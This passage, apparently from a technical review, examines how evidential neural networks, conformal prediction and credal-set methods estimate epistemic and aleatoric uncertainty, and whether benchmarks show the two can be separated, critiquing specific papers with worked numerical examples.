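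Moayedikia calibrates a separate threshold for each combination of available inputs. If predictions from sound alone are often wrong, the calibration scores for that combination are high, and so is its threshold. Prediction sets can therefore be larger when an informative input is missing, even though higher vacuity tends to make them smaller within each combination.

The system aimed for 90 per cent coverage on three real datasets. The first pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits, the second is for classifying sentiment into seven levels, and the third is for detecting humour in talks. The baseline used the same underlying architecture with softmax probabilities and a single threshold for all combinations. The table gives averages over five training runs.

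| Data | Method | Coverage, all inputs (%) | Coverage, some missing (%) | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 classes) | Single threshold | 89 | 67 | 1.79 |
| | Moayedikia | 89 | 89 | 5.65 |
| Sentiment (7 classes) | Single threshold | 88 | 94 | 4.55 |
| | Moayedikia | 89 | 90 | 4.72 |
| Humour (2 classes) | Single threshold | 90 | 95 | 1.83 |
| | Moayedikia | 91 | 90 | 1.72 |

Coverage became much more even, most clearly on the digits, where the baseline's prediction sets had left out the correct answer a third of the time when one input was absent. This required sets that contained an average of more than five of the ten digits.

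Separate thresholds would even out coverage across combinations with any score, because each combination gets its own conformal guarantee. The baseline differs from the new system in both its score and its calibration, and the study did not test a softmax classifier with separate thresholds. The results therefore support calibrating each combination separately, but they do not show that using evidence improved the prediction sets.

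Moayedikia also reports the vacuity of each input beside the prediction set, so a user can see which missing input might explain a large set, which the set alone does not show. On the digits, average combined vacuity was 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with the image alone and 0.37 with sound alone. Accuracy was highest with both inputs and lowest with sound alone. For humour, average combined vacuity was 0.07 to 0.09 with text and 0.19 to 0.20 without it.

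These averages suggest that vacuity reflects how informative the available inputs are. Moayedikia states that vacuity falls with every additional input in the sentiment data, but it was 0.24 for text alone and 0.28 for sound and video together. This exception fits the interpretation, because text was also the most useful input for accuracy.

The signal is less convincing as a warning about the model's ignorance. The missing inputs are already known, and their vacuity is close to 1 by design. A developer could also find out which combinations of inputs work badly by measuring accuracy on labelled cases. The warning would be more useful if it identified the individual cases in which a further input would help. Moayedikia did not test whether it does, and describes the link between a missing input and higher uncertainty as correlational.

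Uncertainty caused by a missing input isn't always epistemic either. As with the blurred scan, more training examples of the same kind may not reduce it, but obtaining the missing input might.

### Evidential intervals with a conformal correction

For numerical outcomes, an evidential network can supply an interval whose width varies with the input, and conformal calibration can then correct it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ConfEviSurrogate*, apply this to surrogate models, which are networks that imitate slow scientific simulations. Their network outputs the four parameters of deep evidential regression for each voxel, a small cell of the simulated volume. The initial interval comes from the Student-t distribution:

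γ ± t × √(β(1 + ν) / (να))

where t is the appropriate quantile of a standard Student-t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom.

Duan and colleagues correct this interval as in conformalised quantile regression, but with a separate threshold for each end. With thresholds of −0.4 for the lower end and 0.1 for the upper end, an initial interval of 3 to 7 becomes 3.4 to 7.1. A given voxel's correction is the same in every new simulation, so any variation in the width of its interval comes from the Student-t distribution.

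With α fixed, a larger epistemic variance widens the initial interval if the aleatoric variance stays the same. But the width, like the likelihood, depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so moving variance between the epistemic and aleatoric parts without changing the total leaves the interval unchanged.

Duan and colleagues add a term to the usual evidential loss, partly to stop ν from approaching zero. The term is the squared error divided by the total variance:

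(y − γ)² × ν(α − 1) / (β(1 + ν))

It also contains β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so it cannot determine the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The split still depends on the penalty on evidence, which Meinert and colleagues showed to be an unreliable way to set it.

As published, the conformal step also guarantees less coverage than its target. For a 90 per cent target, the algorithm sets each end of the interval so that up to 10 per cent of outcomes may fall beyond it. Misses could therefore total 20 per cent, which leaves a guarantee of only 80 per cent coverage. Allowing 5 per cent at each end would restore the 90 per cent guarantee. Duan and colleagues report that coverage after calibration closely followed the target, so their code may differ from the written algorithm.

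The researchers applied the conformal step to two kinds of simulation. For one, which predicts the density of matter in the universe, they used 128 simulations for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. For the other, which models a fluid, they used 2,000, 2,000 and 400 respectively. Calibration narrowed the intervals and matched them better to the target, and 50 calibration simulations were enough for good results on the cosmology data. A third dataset, from an ocean model, had only 90 simulations, so they used the evidential intervals without conformal calibration.

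The network predicted a cosmology simulation in 0.36 seconds, compared with 2.84 seconds for an ensemble of five networks and 25.17 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout. Calibrating all the voxels with 200 simulations took 87 minutes, but each model needs to be calibrated only once.

Duan and colleagues tested the epistemic estimate by calculating its correlation with the size of the prediction error across the voxels of each simulation.

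| Data | Evidential network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Cosmology | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Fluid | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The evidential estimate correlated most strongly with errors on all three datasets. This correlation is useful for finding unreliable regions, but it does not show that the method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. The epistemic variance equals the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so if ν varies little, the two estimates will track errors almost equally well. The comparison leaves out the aleatoric estimate, so it does not show whether the epistemic estimate contains information that the aleatoric one lacks.

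To test the aleatoric estimate, the researchers reduced the resolution of each simulation by four different methods and measured how much the results disagreed. When the network had trained on all four versions, the estimate's correlation with this disagreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.43. This is a reasonable test of whether the estimate responds to lost detail, but the researchers again do not report how the epistemic estimate performed on it.

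### Joint training with intervals of constant width

*CalPro* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) brings conformal prediction into the training of an evidential network. The network estimates the position error of each residue (amino acid) in protein structures predicted by systems such as AlphaFold. It also receives information about which parts of a protein tend to be flexible or disordered.

The training loss has four terms. The first is the evidential likelihood, which fits the errors, and the second penalises excessive evidence. The third penalises low epistemic variance in flexible or disordered regions. The fourth uses a smooth approximation of the conformal threshold so that training can account for calibration. This approximation does not guarantee coverage, so an ordinary split conformal step follows training.

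This final step uses the absolute residual |y − μ| as its score, where μ is the network's prediction. The interval is therefore

μ ± q

with the same q for every residue. The network may report a high epistemic variance for a flexible loop and a low one for a rigid helix, but both get intervals of the same width. The evidential part of the training can still improve μ, and more accurate predictions lead to a smaller q. It cannot make the intervals wider where the model is more ignorant.

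The paper nevertheless describes intervals that widen in flexible regions. It also reports that the success rate in docking, which predicts how a small molecule binds to a protein, rose from 52.3 to 74.8 per cent when the researchers kept only cases with intervals narrower than 1.5 ångströms. If every interval had the same width, this filter would keep either all the cases or none, so the experiment must have used an interval or a measure of uncertainty other than the one in the published formula.

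Shihab and colleagues trained the method on structures measured by X-ray crystallography and tested it on structures measured by cryo-electron microscopy to see how it handled a change in the data. The table shows its coverage with a 90 per cent target.

| Method | X-ray (%) | Cryo-electron microscopy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network without conformal step | 89.1 | 82.3 |
| Ensemble | 89.9 | 83.5 |
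| Conformalised quantile regression | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| Shihab and colleagues, without flexibility data | 90.2 | 84.7 |
| Shihab and colleagues, full method | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The full method lost the least coverage, with a lead of 2.5 points over conformalised quantile regression, but it still fell 3.8 points short of its target. The whole dataset contained only 200 cryo-electron microscopy structures, and the paper gives no margins of error for this comparison. The final interval has a constant width, so the smaller loss cannot come from wider intervals for unfamiliar residues. More accurate predictions on the new structures are a likelier explanation.

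Other results in the paper make each component's contribution unclear. An evidential network without the conformal step covers 89.1 per cent of X-ray cases in one comparison, but removing that step from the full method reduces coverage to 78.3 per cent in another. Removing the evidential part increases the average interval width from 1.42 to 1.98 ångströms, but a conformal baseline without evidential modelling averages 1.52. The paper also states that the method copes well with misleading information about flexibility, but the table for that experiment contains "TODO" in place of every result with corrupted information.

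### Why correct coverage does not validate the split

The earlier distance example also shows that coverage cannot be used to check whether uncertainty has been split correctly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Swapping the two variances in that example left the Student-t distribution unchanged, and a developer could swap them in every output of any trained evidential regression network by replacing ν with 1/ν and β with β/ν. The table includes the resulting intervals.

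| | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| ν | 4 | 0.25 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Aleatoric variance (m²) | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Epistemic variance (m²) | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 90% Student-t interval (m) | 4.11 to 5.89 | 4.11 to 5.89 |

The two versions have the same initial intervals on every calibration case, so they get the same nonconformity scores, thresholds and final intervals. Their coverage is therefore identical, both on average and within any group of cases. Yet one version attributes most of the uncertainty to noise and the other to ignorance, so at least one attribution must be wrong.

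The same holds for any score that depends only on the predicted distribution of outcomes, such as 1 − p_k in classification. Better calibration data cannot help, because calibration compares predictions with outcomes, and both versions make the same predictions.

A developer could instead use the split in the score, for example by dividing each residual by the epistemic standard deviation. The original and swapped networks could then get different intervals, but both would still have the marginal coverage guarantee because it holds for any score, including one based on a wrong epistemic estimate.

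Conditional coverage does not test the separation either. The two networks could differ in how evenly they cover different groups, but even coverage requires the interval widths to match the total error in each group, whatever its cause. In the earlier fog example, the predictions were right on average and all the error came from noise. A network that wrongly called all of this noise epistemic would get 90 per cent coverage in both clear and foggy weather with this score. A network that correctly reported zero epistemic uncertainty could not use the score, because that would mean dividing by zero.

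## What other methods make prediction sets respond to ignorance?

Several methods that don't use evidence enlarge prediction sets where a model lacks relevant data. They rely instead on disagreement among models, a Bayesian model of the errors, or the number of training examples that resemble the new case. All of these depend on the data, whereas the scale of evidence comes mainly from the regularisation weight λ. Most keep the marginal coverage guarantee, but fewer give the user a separate epistemic estimate. In some experiments, the epistemic component barely changed the intervals.

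### Intervals that widen where an ensemble disagrees

Conformalised quantile regression moves both ends of an estimated range by the same amount q for every input. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, argue that the ends should move furthest where the estimated percentiles are least reliable. They train an ensemble of quantile models and use the interval

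l(x) − q g_l(x) to u(x) + q g_u(x)

where l and u are the ensemble's average estimates of the lower and upper percentiles, and g_l and g_u are the standard deviations of those estimates across the ensemble.

Suppose a model predicts drug doses. For a common group of patients, the estimated range is 30 to 90 milligrams, and the estimate of each end has a standard deviation of 1 milligram. For a rare group whose patients need similar doses, the range is 50 to 70 milligrams, with a standard deviation of 5. If q is 2, each end moves out by two standard deviations, so the intervals become 28 to 92 and 40 to 80, and the rare group's interval doubles in width. An earlier variant scaled the adjustment by the width of the range, which mainly reflects noise. It would widen the common group's interval three times as much as the rare group's, even though the common group's estimates are more precise.

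The method assumes that the initial ranges are too narrow, as they usually are with neural networks. If they are too wide, q is negative, and the intervals shrink most where the ensemble disagrees most. The method can require little extra computation, because developers can use the trees of a random forest, or versions of a neural network from successive stages of its training, as the ensemble.

### A Bayesian model of the errors

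*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* introduces EPICSCORE, which works with any nonconformity score. EPICSCORE fits a Bayesian model on half of the calibration set to predict how the score is distributed at each input. It then converts each score in the other half to a percentile of the predicted distribution and takes the conformal threshold from those percentiles.

If the threshold is the 93rd percentile, the interval for a distance extends to the 93rd percentile of the predicted error. That percentile might be 1 metre where the calibration set contains many similar scenes, and 3 metres where it contains few and the Bayesian model is unsure how large the errors are. If the predicted distributions converge to the true ones as the calibration set grows, coverage approaches the target at every input. With a limited calibration set, the method guarantees only marginal coverage.

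The epistemic uncertainty here is about the size of the model's errors, so more calibration data reduces it. EPICSCORE combines this uncertainty with noise in one distribution and does not report it separately.

The researchers compared methods on 13 datasets, using 40 per cent of each for calibration. They measured the interval score, which combines an interval's width with a penalty for misses. The version of EPICSCORE based on a neural network with dropout had a better average score than Rossellini and colleagues' scaling method on ten datasets, though some of the differences were small. The scaling method beat ordinary conformalised quantile regression on nine.

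### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each kind of uncertainty its own weight:

interval = f(x) ± (γ₁ × aleatoric(x) + γ₂ × epistemic(x))

CLEAR's epistemic estimate is the spread of predictions from 100 models, each trained on a different resampling of the data. Its aleatoric estimate comes from quantile models fitted to the residuals. CLEAR tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, from 0 to 100, and finds the smallest γ₁ that reaches the target coverage for each. It then keeps the ratio whose intervals have the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both width and misses. An exact coverage guarantee requires separate data for choosing the ratio and for calibration, but the main experiments used the same data for both.

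On 17 datasets, intervals based only on the epistemic estimate were on average 17.5 per cent wider than CLEAR's, and intervals based only on a standard noise estimate were 28.3 per cent wider. When the researchers fitted the noise-only method to residuals, its intervals were only 3 per cent wider than CLEAR's, but its quantile loss was 9.4 per cent higher. Most of CLEAR's reduction in width relative to the standard noise-only method therefore came from a better noise estimate. CLEAR also beat both of Rossellini and colleagues' methods on 14 of the 17 datasets.

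Azizi and colleagues tested whether the weights identify the main source of uncertainty by predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa, with different numbers of features and amounts of training data.

| Features | Share of training data | γ₂/γ₁ | Epistemic part / aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 100% | 14.45 | 7.72 |
| 80 | 50% | 17.97 | 14.09 |
| 80 | 20% | 100 | 250.5 |

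The ratio moves in the right direction, but its size is not a credible measurement. With the same 80 features, the noise in house prices does not depend on the number of houses in the training set, so the aleatoric part should stay constant. If it had, the rise in the ratio from 7.72 to 250.5 would have widened the average interval about 29-fold, from $56,000 to $1.6 million. The aleatoric part almost certainly shrank instead. The final weight ratio of 100 is also the highest value CLEAR tries. Azizi and colleagues consider the ratio interpretable only when both underlying estimates are reliable apart from their scale.

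### Counting similar examples in the last layer

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, obtain both estimates from one network. The network predicts a value μ(x) and a noise variance h²(x), and its last hidden layer represents each input as a list of numbers φ(x). After training, a Laplace approximation replaces the final layer's fixed weights with a normal distribution around them. The interval is

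μ(x) ± q √v(x), where v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)

A = cI + Σ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ / h²(xᵢ)

The second term of v is the epistemic variance. The matrix A is a sum over the training examples in which noisy ones count less. I is the identity matrix, and the constant c sets how tightly the weights are constrained before any data are used.

In a simplified example, the last layer represents daylight, foggy and night photographs as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The epistemic variance for a kind of photograph with n training examples is then 1/(c + n/h²). The table uses c = 1 and q = 1.64.

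| Photographs | Training examples | Noise variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 400 | 1 | 0.002 | ±1.64 m |
| Fog | 400 | 9 | 0.022 | ±4.93 m |
| Night | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | ±1.83 m |

The epistemic variance would fall to 0.03 with 30 night photographs, so the formula passes the sample-size test as long as the representation stays fixed. If there were no night photographs, the variance would be 1 and the interval would be ±2.32 metres, because c limits how far ignorance can widen the interval.

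Real networks learn a new representation each time they are trained. When Kim and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 2,000 examples, the epistemic share of the variance fluctuated, though it was lowest at 2,000. The share responded more clearly when they removed examples from a single region.

They also tested a problem with two regions that had equal noise but very different amounts of training data. The full method's intervals were 4.40 times as wide in the sparse region as in the dense one. Without the epistemic term, the ratio was 4.44, so the learned "noise" variance must have absorbed much of the model's error in the sparse region. Both versions covered about 90 per cent of sparse cases, as intended. EPICSCORE covered 91 per cent, and Rossellini and colleagues' scaling method covered 82 per cent.

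On eight real datasets, adding the epistemic term made intervals 1.3 per cent narrower on average and improved the interval score by 1.1 per cent. EPICSCORE's intervals were 7.6 per cent wider than those of the noise-only version, and the scaling method's were 35.5 per cent wider. These two comparisons don't isolate the effect of accounting for epistemic uncertainty, because the methods used different underlying models. Intervals from ordinary conformalised quantile regression, which doesn't account for epistemic uncertainty, were 40.2 per cent wider.

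The main experiments on EPICSCORE, CLEAR and CLAPS do not include evidential regression, so they provide no direct evidence about which approach gives better intervals.

Requiring coverage far from the training data can make predictions too vague to be useful, as the results in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) show. The method widens predictions as inputs get farther from the training data, and it covered every outcome on eight datasets, including outcomes outside the training range. Each prediction is a band of possible distributions. On power plant data, the bands were on average 65 times as wide as the range containing the middle 90 per cent of outcomes, even for familiar inputs.

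### Covering every distribution in a credal set

For classification, EPICSCORE averages the class probabilities over the plausible models and builds an adaptive prediction set from the average. Two scans with the same average therefore get the same set, even if the models agree about one and disagree about the other. The evidential systems in the previous section have a similar limitation.

Bernoulli prediction sets, which Javanmardi and colleagues propose, use the disagreement directly. They start from a credal set, such as all weighted averages of an ensemble's predictions. Each label k enters the prediction set with a probability b_k, which the method chooses to

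minimise b₁ + … + b_K

subject to Σ b_k p_k ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution p in the credal set

Suppose δ is 0.1, so the prediction set must have at least 90 per cent coverage. If two models both give a scan a 90 per cent probability of being healthy, the set {healthy} is enough. If one model says 100 per cent and the other 80 per cent, the average is still 90 per cent, but {healthy} would have only 80 per cent coverage if the second model were right. The method therefore also includes "diseased" half the time, which raises coverage under the second model to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The disagreement increases the expected set size from 1 to 1.5.

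The size of the prediction set still does not show what caused the uncertainty. The credal set might contain only the 50/50 distribution for the blurred scan, and every distribution from certainly healthy to certainly diseased for the unknown disease. The expected size of the prediction set is 1.8 in both cases.

A credal set is valid if it contains the true label distribution. If the credal set for every input is valid, Bernoulli prediction sets achieve the chosen conditional coverage for every input and are the smallest sets guaranteed to do so. This does not contradict the impossibility result for conditional coverage, because validity is a strong assumption about the unknown true distribution.

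Javanmardi and colleagues tested real ensembles on data where several people had labelled each case, and treated the distribution of labels as the truth. The target was 90 per cent conditional coverage, but the prediction sets reached it for only 52 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, 61 per cent of sentence pairs, and 33 per cent of MRI scans judged for quality. The ensembles' credal sets were therefore often invalid.

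Calibration can correct this if label distributions are available for the calibration cases. In the experiments, it raised the three shares to between 90 and 94 per cent. The average set size rose from 1.09 to 1.45 for the photographs, but reached 1.93 out of two labels for the MRI scans, so most of those sets contained both labels. With a single label for each calibration case, the share for CIFAR-10 stayed at 52 per cent.

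Conformalised credal sets, introduced in 2024, calibrate the credal set itself. One version measures the distance between the predicted and true label distributions on calibration cases, uses those distances to set a conformal threshold, and includes every distribution within that threshold of a new prediction. The credal set then contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, on average over inputs. Lowering this probability from 90 to 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 reduced the average Bernoulli prediction set from 6.55 labels to 1.72. However, this version uses the same threshold for every input, so it does not give unfamiliar cases a larger margin than familiar ones.

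### A credal set from conformal p-values

Chau and colleagues instead derive a credal set from conformal prediction's own output. They first raise the largest p-value to 1. The credal set then contains every distribution in which the probability of any group of labels is at most the group's largest p-value. With α_j for the j-th largest p-value and α_{K+1} = 0, one summary of the credal set is

U = Σ (α_j − α_{j+1}) log₂ j

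U is the logarithm of the prediction set's size, averaged over all error rates. With three labels and an error rate of δ = 0.05, p-values of (1, 0.04, 0.03) and (1, 0.01, 0.01) both give a set of one label, but U is 0.058 for the first and 0.016 for the second.

In selective prediction, Chau and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over a range of rejection rates. On ImageNetV2, the average accuracy was 88.1 per cent with U, against 87.1 with the best set size and 86.9 with the largest class probability. On CIFAR-100, U tied with entropy. But with three other nonconformity scores, the largest class probability beat all five credal summaries on average in every test.

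The approach needs no new model, but its summaries still measure only total uncertainty. Chau and colleagues also prove that the approach fails for common forms of conformal regression. Converting numerical outcomes to p-values discards the locations and widths of the intervals. What remains is identical for every input, so a summary of it cannot show which cases are more uncertain.

### Separate flags from credal and interval evidential classifiers

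*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) proposes two classifiers that abstain when total uncertainty is too high and report whether it is mainly epistemic or aleatoric. Otherwise, they return the smallest set of labels with the required probability. The coverage of these sets depends on the assumption that the true distribution is among the classifier's candidate distributions, and there is no conformal guarantee.

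The credal version trains several posterior networks and forms a credal set from their predictions. The lowest entropy in the set estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the highest estimates total uncertainty, and the difference estimates epistemic uncertainty. To save computation, the algorithm replaces the highest entropy in the set with an upper bound. For M networks, this bound is log₂ M plus the highest entropy of any single network's prediction.

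This bound makes the flags unreliable. Suppose three networks make almost the same prediction about ten classes, each with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true epistemic part is close to zero because the networks barely disagree. But the bound is 1.5 + 1.58 = 3.08 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, so the system may abstain. If it does, it reports too much epistemic uncertainty, because less than half of the 3.08 bits is aleatoric. When there are at least as many networks as classes, the bound always reaches the maximum. A system with three networks would therefore abstain on every case in a two-class task.

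The same effect appears in the published results. When Caprio and colleagues increased the number of networks from seven to ten, the average epistemic estimate rose by 0.357 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That increase equals the natural logarithm of 10/7, which is how much the bound grows even without any extra disagreement.

The credal classifier detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary ensemble of three posterior networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, its detection score was 78.0 per cent and the ensemble's was 75.2. Its prediction sets were less useful, containing on average between 5.3 and 7.0 of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, depending on the network design.

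The interval version needs only one network. It allows the predicted probabilities to vary by a factor of up to 1 + d before rescaling, and sets the aleatoric share of uncertainty to 1/(1 + d)². The value of d depends on how far the prediction set's total probability exceeds the target. For class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02 and a 95 per cent target, the set contains the first three classes and d is 1.58, so 85 per cent of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. If the last two probabilities were 0.051 and 0.049, the epistemic share would be only about 4 per cent. This share does not measure ignorance, because a nearly certain prediction gives a very large d and an epistemic share close to 100 per cent.

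### Coverage, epistemic estimates and cost

The table compares the methods on four points. "Models" means the number of models a developer must train.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage | Separate epistemic estimate | Falls with more data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossellini and colleagues | Marginal | Yes, for each end | Usually | An ensemble, sometimes from one training run |
| EPICSCORE | Marginal | No | Yes, with calibration data | Predictor and Bayesian model |
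| CLEAR | Marginal, with separate calibration data | Yes | Usually | 100 resampled models in the tests |
| CLAPS | Marginal | Yes | Yes, with a fixed representation | One |
| Bernoulli prediction sets | Conditional, if the credal set is valid | No single number | Depends on the credal set | Usually an ensemble |
| Credal set from p-values | Marginal, from the conformal sets | No | No separate estimate | One |
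| Credal evidential classifier | Only under its assumption | Yes, but distorted by the bound | Not tested | Three in the main tests |
| Interval evidential classifier | Only under its assumption | Yes, but unrelated to ignorance | No reason to expect it | One |

"Usually" reflects Young's finding that ensemble disagreement can vanish without relevant data.

CLAPS is the closest alternative to evidential regression, because it also estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a single network. Its epistemic variance comes from the training examples, whereas evidential regression relies on a penalty to set the split between them. But like a posterior network, CLAPS depends on the learned representation. If the network represents a night photograph as a daylight one, its epistemic variance will be 0.002 no matter how few night photographs it was trained on.

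## Do the two estimates come apart when tested?

Tests separate the two estimates only partly. In the most favourable results, an ensemble's epistemic estimate rises when researchers remove training data and barely changes when they add noise to the labels, but its aleatoric estimate changes in both cases. The evidence for separation is weaker for evidential networks. Their two estimates ranked images in much the same order in the 2024 benchmark that first measured separation on a large scale.

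### Changing one thing at a time

The sample-size test changes only the amount of training data. A complete test also adds noise while keeping the amount of data fixed, and records both estimates each time.

| Change | Epistemic estimate should | Aleatoric estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle more of the training labels, same number of examples | Stay nearly constant | Rise |
| Remove training examples, same label noise | Rise | Stay constant |
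| Present clear but unfamiliar inputs | Rise | Stay low |

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) requires each estimate to change with its own kind of uncertainty but not with the other kind. Suppose a system computes a single uncertainty score and reports half of it as epistemic and half as aleatoric. Removing data raises both halves, and so does adding noise. A researcher who checks only the epistemic half when removing data, and only the aleatoric half when adding noise, will wrongly conclude that the system separates the two. The paper calls this the total uncertainty trap.

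The word "nearly" in the first row matters. The next table applies Bayes' rule, with a flat Dirichlet prior, to 100 labels for one input with two possible classes.

| Labels seen | Dirichlet | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | (101, 1) | 0.051 | 0.0041 |
| 99 and 1 | (100, 2) | 0.092 | 0.0045 |
| 50 and 50 | (51, 51) | 0.688 | 0.0049 |

From the top row to the bottom, the aleatoric part grows more than 13-fold, while the epistemic part grows by less than a fifth. The epistemic estimate should therefore stay nearly constant for classification with the entropy formula.

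Epistemic variance should grow with the noise in the data. The average of n measurements with noise variance σ² has an error variance of σ²/n, so tripling the standard deviation of the noise should make the epistemic variance nine times as large. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) presents a regression method whose epistemic estimate did not change when the noise tripled, and describes this as reassuring. With plenty of data, the correct increase may be too small to see, but with little data, a constant estimate would be a fault. The paper's other result, which is easier to interpret, is that the network's epistemic estimate peaked exactly where the noise did when the network was trained only on ordinary pairs of inputs and outcomes.

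The entropy formula cannot meet the requirement in the third row of the first table, because it counts most of a flat Dirichlet's uncertainty as aleatoric. A rise in the aleatoric estimate on unfamiliar inputs may therefore come from the formula rather than the network.

Checking the size of the aleatoric estimate, not just its direction, requires knowing the true noise level. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this requirement as a main obstacle. Only two of the five groups of datasets in its experiments were suitable for this check, one from computer simulations and one with several age estimates for each photographed face.

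### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Many papers test only whether the epistemic estimate is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Total uncertainty usually rises on unfamiliar inputs too, so a system that labels half of its total uncertainty epistemic would do as well on this test as one that uses the total. Shen and colleagues' networks also did well on it, even though their estimates barely changed with the amount of data.

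Another problem is that researchers often make unfamiliar images by blurring familiar ones or adding visual noise. A blurred image is unlike the training data, but it also contains less information about its label, so both kinds of uncertainty should rise. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of ensembles of programs that outline a brain region in scans, describes the same problem in its own results. Poor image quality increases aleatoric uncertainty, and it can also make the ensemble's members disagree if their training data differed from the poor images in different ways. The study concludes that entropy, variance and mutual information from such an ensemble cannot easily be assigned to either kind of uncertainty. A fairer test would use sharp pictures of unfamiliar objects.

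### The 2024 benchmark

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that the two estimates interact during learning and that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles separated the two estimates best, while Flipout, which adds randomness to a network's weights, gave an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and, for all but one method, ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution. These include dropout, ensembles, the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, and the posterior network. For each of the twelve, they used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty into its two parts, then computed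 the rank correlation between them, which is 1 if the images rank in the same order on both parts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. A second formula for dividing uncertainty gave similar results.

Even accurate estimates of the two uncertainties would be somewhat correlated on ImageNet, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones and a model should therefore have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found correlations of at most 0.45. However, a few annotators give only a rough measure of an image's true ambiguity, and this noise lowers the measured correlation, so the unavoidable part could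 be larger.

De Jong and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in a dataset, good estimates of them must be correlated, so a high correlation cannot prove that the estimates fail to separate them. Rank correlation also ignores how much each estimate changes. In the table of 100 labels, the epistemic and aleatoric parts have a rank correlation of 1 because they rise together, even though the epistemic part hardly changes.

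That defence doesn't much help someone who has to pick out the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. If every input has about the same total evidence, ranking by mutual information picks out roughly the noisiest inputs. The theorem of Shen and colleagues predicts this situation for posterior networks, so we would expect them to show a high rank correlation on familiar images.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the estimates on practical tasks. They compared aleatoric estimates with the entropy of labels from several annotators per image. Almost all methods had a rank correlation with this entropy of between 0.37 and 0.46, so no method stood out. They tested epistemic estimates by using them to detect corrupted images. The best score computed from a second-order distribution was often not the one meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. When they replaced the best score of one small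 ensemble with its mutual information, the ensemble detected corrupted images no better than an ordinary classifier.

Using a separate score for each kind of uncertainty worked better than deriving both estimates from one distribution. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. It detected corrupted images best, was unrelated to annotator disagreement, and had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. But the researchers had tuned it on the same kind and strength of corruption used in the test, and it no longer did best when they made the corruption slightly stronger.

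The evidential networks were the best at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones. But they were also less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when networks of similar accuracy were compared. When systems could decline to classify their most uncertain images, the evidential networks' lower accuracy outweighed their better ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

### Later benchmarks

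In the February 2026 version of their paper, de Jong and colleagues ran both halves of the test. They trained four kinds of model on 1 to 100 per cent of the data, then shuffled 0 to 100 per cent of the labels, and repeated everything five times. They used two image collections, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. They compared the entropy formula with an extension of Kendall and Gal's method to classification, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit.

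The logit method failed to separate the two uncertainties. Its epistemic estimate rose with label noise, with a correlation above 0.725, and when the method used dropout, the estimate did not fall consistently as the training set grew. The entropy formula separated them better. With an ensemble of ten networks, its epistemic estimate tracked changes in training set size with a correlation above 0.95, and label noise affected it only slightly.

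The aleatoric estimate was the weaker of the two. On CIFAR-10, it rose as the training set grew for every kind of model, although the noise had not changed. Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. Training time may explain the difference, because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. Training for many passes on a few images can make a network memorise them and give overconfident predictions, which makes the aleatoric estimate too low, while stopping early leaves the predictions underconfident and the estimate too high. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate also passed both halves of the test, but the aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

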